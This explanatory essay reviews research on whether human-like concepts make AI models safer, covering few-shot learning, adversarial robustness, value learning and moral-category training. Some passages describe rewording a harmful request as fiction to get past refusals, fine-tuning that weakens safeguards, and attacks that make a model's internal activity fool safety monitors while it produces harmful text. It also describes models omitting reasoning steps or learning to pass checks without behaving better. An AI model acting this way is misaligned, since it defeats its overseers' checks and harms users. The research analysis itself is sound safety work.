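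Checking citations is the most convincing remedy for false ones, because it doesn't depend on anyone's intuitions about the model. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for doing this. Even a user who trusts the chatbot completely can look up whether a case exists, but someone has to read the decision to find out whether it supports the argument, as Brinsa's lawyer found.

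## Training experiments: whether human-like representations make models safer

The second argument for human-like systems is that they may be more likely to apply instructions as intended in new situations. Nobody can list in advance every case an instruction should cover. A parent who tells a household robot not to give the baby grapes also means cherries and nuts. A robot that groups these foods as choking hazards can apply the instruction to all of them, but one that groups grapes with wine and vinegar may still give the baby a cherry.

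Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A system whose concepts resemble people's will generalise from a few examples as people do.
2. This is true of values as well as objects.
3. Developers can train a system to have more human-like concepts, and it will then generalise better.
4. A system that generalises values as people do will act on them, even in situations nobody foresaw.

### Learning from few examples

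*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) illustrates the first step with a 16th-century alchemist watching a modern chemist. Both see the same reaction, but the alchemist would probably learn little from it because he sorts materials so differently.

Their theory imagines a teacher, Alice, who describes a new object to a student, Bob, by answering questions like "Is it closer to the dog than to the car?" Bob uses the answers to place the object in his own arrangement of things. If ε is the share of such comparisons on which the two disagree, each answer gives Bob this many bits of useful information:

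C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

The number of answers the student needs is proportional to 1/C. If he and the teacher disagree on 10% of comparisons, he needs about 1.9 times as many answers as he would with perfect agreement, and at 30% he needs 8.4 times as many. At 50% he learns nothing from the answers. Above 50% he needs fewer answers again, because a student who disagrees with his teacher 90% of the time can reverse every answer and do as well as one who disagrees 10% of the time. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped curve, with good learning at both very high and very low alignment.

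Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. Models with high or low alignment with these judgements learned new categories from a few pictures better than models with medium alignment. Alignment predicted about 20% of the variation in learning from a single example. The researchers also tested the models on unusual pictures. The table shows the average share of these pictures that each group of five models identified correctly, with alignment measured by Pearson correlation.

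| Pictures | Most aligned | Nearest the average | Least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most models | 60% | 10% | 31% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 62% | 39% | 51% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48% | 27% | 38% |

The most aligned models did best on every test, but some may have done so because they were better models overall. After controlling for accuracy on ordinary photographs, the correlations between test scores and a model's distance from average alignment were only 0.11–0.24.

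The U shape is also weaker support for the theory than it looks. The theory puts the bottom of the curve at 50% agreement, which is chance, but the experiment centred it on the average model. A network trained on photographs probably agrees with people more often than chance, so the models on the left of the curve are unlikely to be able to succeed by reversing every answer. Some of them belong to one family, BEiT, whose members all had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, perhaps because of their training.

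Models can learn well from few examples without human-like representations. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that high alignment with human representations is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary. They also warn that raising a model's alignment from low to moderate could make the model perform worse.

### Resistance to attack

These tests use odd photographs, but an attacker can also make a model misidentify a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, attacked 118 vision models in this way and compared the results with the models' scores on 106 benchmarks. Average similarity to recordings from the visual areas of primate brains explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7% under the weakest attack and had no significant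 relationship with robustness under the stronger ones. As the attacks got stronger, higher scores on many of the individual behavioural benchmarks were associated with lower robustness.

A few benchmarks predicted robustness much better, including tests of whether a model recognises an object by its shape when it has the texture of something else. So it matters in which ways a model is human-like, and averaging over dozens of benchmarks hides this.

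Making a model more robust may also make its representations more human-like. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reports that networks trained to resist adversarial attacks rely more on features that people find meaningful, although nobody trained them to match people. Because comparing finished models can't show which causes which, researchers have to change how human-like a model is and see whether it becomes safer.

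### Learning values by trial and error

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested the second step, from objects to values. They wrote 50 descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper and wearing a scary costume to a costume party. One group of 200 people rated how similar pairs of actions were. Another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, honesty and fairness. The researchers also obtained similarities for every pair from twenty language models.

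A simple learning program, the agent, used one model's table of similarities to learn people's scores by trial and error. This is a "multi-armed bandit" task, named after slot machines, and it ran as follows:

1. The researchers set aside 25 actions for learning and 25 for a later test.
2. At each of 1,000 turns, the agent had ten of the learning actions to choose from. It predicted a score for each from the scores of similar actions it had already tried.
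3. It chose one, usually with a high predicted score but sometimes one it was unsure about.
4. It received people's average score for that action, with a little random noise, and updated its predictions.
5. In the later test, it chose among the 25 new actions and learned nothing further.

The theory behind the experiment shows why the similarities matter. In its simplest case, the agent has tried two actions and predicts the score of a third:

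prediction = s(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + t)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the known actions' scores, measured from a neutral point. The new action has similarity s to each known action, and the known actions have similarity t to each other. Suppose stealing sweets scores −30, stealing a coin scores −40, and t is 0.6. If the agent's table lists picking a pocket as 0.8 similar to both, the agent predicts a score of −35. If the table lists the similarity as only 0.2, the agent predicts about −9 and is more likely to try picking a pocket to learn its score.

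The next table shows how the agents' results correlated with how closely their similarities matched people's. An action counted as bad if people scored it below 50.

| Value | Average score while learning | Bad actions while learning | Average score on new actions | Bad actions among new ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
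| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |

The agents with more human-like similarities clearly did better on new actions. The main exception among the ten scales was how difficult an action is, which depends on who is doing it.

The evidence that agents with more human-like similarities learned more safely is mixed. For four of the ten values, including morality and compassion, these agents took more bad actions while learning. Wynn and colleagues explain that these actions mostly scored just under 50, and that the agents took far fewer very bad ones. The agents' higher average scores fit this explanation, but the claim of safer learning then depends on whether one measures harm by the number of bad actions or by their severity.

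The researchers also mixed increasing amounts of people's similarities into each language model's, and the agents' results improved for every model. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the correlations. As a control, they tried similarities based only on the length of each description. While learning morality, an agent with people's similarities took about 38 bad actions in 1,000 turns, compared with 594 for one with the length-based similarities. When the scores depended on length, the length-based similarities did better, with 31 bad actions compared with 72. So human-like similarities suit tasks that depend on what people care about, but aren't better in general.

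The effect was much weaker in chatbots. When nine of them chose the actions directly, the correlation between alignment and average score was 0.1. Most averaged less than one immoral action in the whole task, which left little room for improvement. Yet even GPT-4, whose similarities matched people's best, correlated with them at only 0.40, so a chatbot can evidently avoid immoral actions without representing actions quite as people do.

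### Training on similarity judgements

Training on human judgements is a more direct test of the third step. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) did this with image models in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. Their method, AligNet, first adjusts a large "teacher" model to predict people's odd-one-out choices about the THINGS objects, including how divided people were. The researchers then used the teacher to predict choices for a much larger set of photographs, in groups of three, and trained other models to reproduce its probabilities while keeping those models' weights close to their original values.

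Before this training, one model placed lizards near plants and fruit, which can have similar colours and backgrounds. Afterwards it placed them near other animals. On odd-one-out questions about broadly different things, the models' agreement with people's majority choice rose from 36–57% to 66–69%. Guessing would give 33%, and an individual person agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time. The trained models also became less certain about the choices that took people longer.

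The models also improved at practical tasks. When learning categories from one labelled picture per category, they did better in 32 of 40 comparisons. On the photographs that fool most models, their accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Because the researchers changed the models' representations and measured the result, this evidence supports the third step better than any comparison of finished models, at least for images.

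But matching people more closely doesn't always help. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) notes that crude ways of forcing a match have made models worse at other tasks. A method called gLocal avoids this by changing the broad arrangement of items while preserving which ones are close neighbours.

### Training on answers or on moral categories

A chatbot that won't explain how to poison a neighbour may comply if asked to write the explanation into a scene in a novel. Most people would see that the two requests could do the same harm. A system that responds mainly to wording can miss a hostile aim when the request is reworded, and it can also fail on an altered riddle, which keeps the familiar words but changes the problem.

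Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, connect this weakness to how models organise moral concepts. They start from prototype theory, which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed in the 1970s. It holds that people organise a category around typical cases and judge other cases by how closely they resemble the typical ones. For example, beating a stranger for fun is a typical case of cruelty, while leaving a colleague out of a lunch invitation is a marginal one. Someone who meets an unfamiliar kind of cruelty can still recognise it because it resembles the typical cases.

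Li and colleagues examined 23 language models and found that they often failed to keep opposed moral categories apart, or to preserve how typical each case was of its category. Larger models and models at different stages of safety training had the same problem.

The researchers then trained models in two ways on the same 251,334 human moral annotations. In the first, which resembles ordinary safety training, a model learned to give the same judgements as people. The second, representational similarity optimisation, adjusted the model's internal activity so that it categorised situations as people did, without grading the model's answers.

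| Effect on | Training on answers | Training on representations |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit moral judgements | Learned the intended judgements | Smaller gains |
| Organisation of moral categories | Largely unchanged | Closer to people's |
| Resistance to hostile requests | Fell | Rose |

The rise in resistance held across models of different sizes, several benchmarks and several methods of attack.

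This is the most direct evidence for the safety argument in language models. The model whose answers to moral questions improved more became easier to trick, while the other became harder to trick. Both kinds of training used the same annotations, so extra moral information can't explain the difference. Comparing the models only on moral questions would have favoured the one that training made easier to trick.

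The abstract gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and how much the result matters in practice depends on the size. A consistent improvement could be a cut in successful attacks from 40% to 35% or from 40% to 2%.

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that further training can weaken a chatbot's existing safeguards, even when the new training data are harmless. The training on answers may have weakened safeguards in the same way, regardless of its effect, if any, on moral concepts. That could explain half of the result, but not why the other kind of training made models more resistant.

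The models may have become more resistant because their categories were more human-like, or just because harmful and harmless requests were further apart. In 2024 Andy Zou and colleagues made models harder to trick by disrupting their internal activity whenever they began to produce something harmful, without trying to imitate human concepts. *BIRD* describes a method that copies the structure of a well-behaved model's representations into another model. The method made image models more robust and, combined with training on people's preferences, made language models safer. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (2026) trained models to represent requests consistently across languages, which made them about as safe in all of those languages as in English.

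All three methods changed representations and improved safety, but none needed human similarity judgements. To isolate the benefit of human-like categories, researchers could train one model on people's moral categories and another on categories that are just as well separated but don't reflect people's judgements of how typical each case is. If both models resisted attacks equally well, prototype theory would explain little of the improvement.

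After Zou and colleagues published their defence, others found ways around it. A fair test of whether human-like categories make models safer would therefore let attackers study the trained model and design attacks against it.

### Moral concepts that models already have

Other researchers view models' moral concepts more favourably. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a robust match between models' internal activity and people's moral perceptions. It uses moral foundations theory, which divides morality into concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained a probe for each of six foundations on models that had only been pretrained. The probes found six distinct directions in the models' activity. The average similarity between two directions was about 0.22–0.27, where 1 means identical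 and 0 means unrelated. The pattern was similar in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

These results may be compatible with those of Li and colleagues. A model can have separate directions for care and fairness without ranking acts of cruelty by how typical they are. A probe can also find a distinction that makes up only a small part of a model's activity, whereas the distances between situations depend on all of that activity. The distances may therefore fail to separate opposed categories because the model represents the distinction weakly, rather than not at all.

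A model can represent a distinction without using it. In *Decoded but Unused*, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz tested models on descriptions of the same event in different moral terms. They could read the moral framing from a pretrained model's activity, but this information had no causal effect on the model's judgement until after instruction tuning.

This is a problem for using a similarity score as a safety test. A model could have human-like moral concepts without those concepts affecting its behaviour, much as two networks with the same representations can give different answers. Li and colleagues partly avoid the problem by testing behaviour as well. But their result shows only that one way of improving the score also improved behaviour, and another way might not.

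Efforts to use brain data have achieved less. *Inducing human-like biases in moral reasoning LMs* describes an "inconclusive attempt" to make three older language models' moral reasoning more human-like by training them on brain scans of people making moral judgements.

### Shared concepts and different goals

The fourth step, from understanding values to acting on them, is the weakest. A con artist needs to understand trust well, and he uses that understanding to rob people. In the bandit experiment, the agents learned to act well because the researchers rewarded them for it. If the researchers had reversed the sign of every score, the formula's predictions would have reversed too, and the same human-like similarities would have helped the agents find the worst actions just as quickly.

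Wynn and colleagues accept this, and describe representational alignment as helpful but not sufficient. A defender of the argument can add that many failures don't come from bad goals. The robot that offers the baby a cherry is trying to follow its instructions, and better concepts would help it do so. That seems right, but it limits the argument to mistakes a system makes while trying to follow instructions. If training has given a system some other goal, a better understanding of people could make it more dangerous.

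Human-like concepts don't remove the incentives behind many of a model's errors. A model that developers reward for guessing will probably keep guessing, even if its concepts match people's.

Li and colleagues' experiment partly addresses this, because the model trained on answers did what its training rewarded but became easier to trick. Training on representations may therefore avoid some of the problems caused by rewarding answers. But their study concerned moral judgements and hostile requests. None of the training experiments described here counted invented facts or misapplied solutions, so they are not direct evidence that such training reduces either.

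### Whose categories to copy

Some human categories are not worth copying. Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that models could reflect or even amplify the social biases in human data. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that human judgement has flaws and contradictions, so a perfect match may not be desirable. In some fields human categories are unhelpful. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold should follow physics, whether or not people find the result intuitive.

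People also disagree with one another. In the AligNet study, individuals often disagreed with the majority about which of three pictures was the odd one out, and people are unlikely to agree more on moral questions. Wynn and colleagues collected their ratings from English-speaking internet users in the United States, who they acknowledge don't represent everyone. *The Straight and Narrow* (2026) finds that models' moral representations in English and Chinese overlap but are not the same. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* raised safety scores by making all languages match English, but those scores don't measure whether the method also replaced Chinese moral distinctions with English ones.

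One reply is to match each user or community instead of an average person. Wynn and colleagues suggest this for difficulty ratings, which vary from person to person. Collecting enough ratings would be difficult, though. Fifty actions make 1,225 pairs, and 1,000 actions would make 499,500, far more than any individual could rate. A model could estimate most of the ratings from a small sample, as the teacher did in AligNet, but the other models would then learn its errors too.

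A better reply to the worry about bias is that language models already learn human biases from text, whether or not anyone aligns their representations. An explicit set of judgements at least lets people inspect and dispute what developers are training a model to copy, though it doesn't settle whose judgements should count.

### Reading a model's concepts

Human-like representations might also make models easier to oversee. Overseers now rely heavily on the reasoning that models write out before answering, but a model may solve a problem without writing out its steps, or leave out an important one. If written reasoning becomes less informative, overseers will need to rely more on models' internal activity, which should be easier to interpret if it is organised around concepts that people share.

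There is some evidence for this in vision models. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports a strong correlation between how closely models match people's broad similarity judgements and how easily people can interpret them. Models that looked at the same parts of a picture as people do were not significantly easier to interpret. But the published statistics imply that this second comparison included only six models, too few to rule out even a fairly large effect.

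The Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* presents AligNet as making AI less of a "black box". AligNet was shown to improve how well models match people's judgements and classify pictures, but these results don't establish whether it helps an overseer notice that a model is about to make a mistake. A better test would be to have people inspect models with and without the training and try to predict the models' errors.

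Researchers can also find familiar concepts in models that weren't specially trained to match people. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and examined how they relate to safety-relevant behaviour. The features for known and unknown names in Gemma are another example. So training a model to be more human-like may add little to what researchers can already find.

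Monitoring a model's representations also has some of the same weaknesses as monitoring its written reasoning. In 2024 Luke Bailey and colleagues designed attacks that made a model's internal activity look harmless to monitoring programs while the model still produced harmful text. Developers who train a model to have human-like representations and then use those representations to check its safety should also confirm that it hasn't learned to pass the check without behaving better.

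A model may also use concepts that people don't have. Forcing these into human categories could make the model less capable, or make its activity look familiar while hiding what matters. People could instead learn the model's concepts. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, who then did better on puzzles that used those concepts. But few overseers will know their subject as well as grandmasters know chess, and chess positions are much easier to check than a chatbot's advice.
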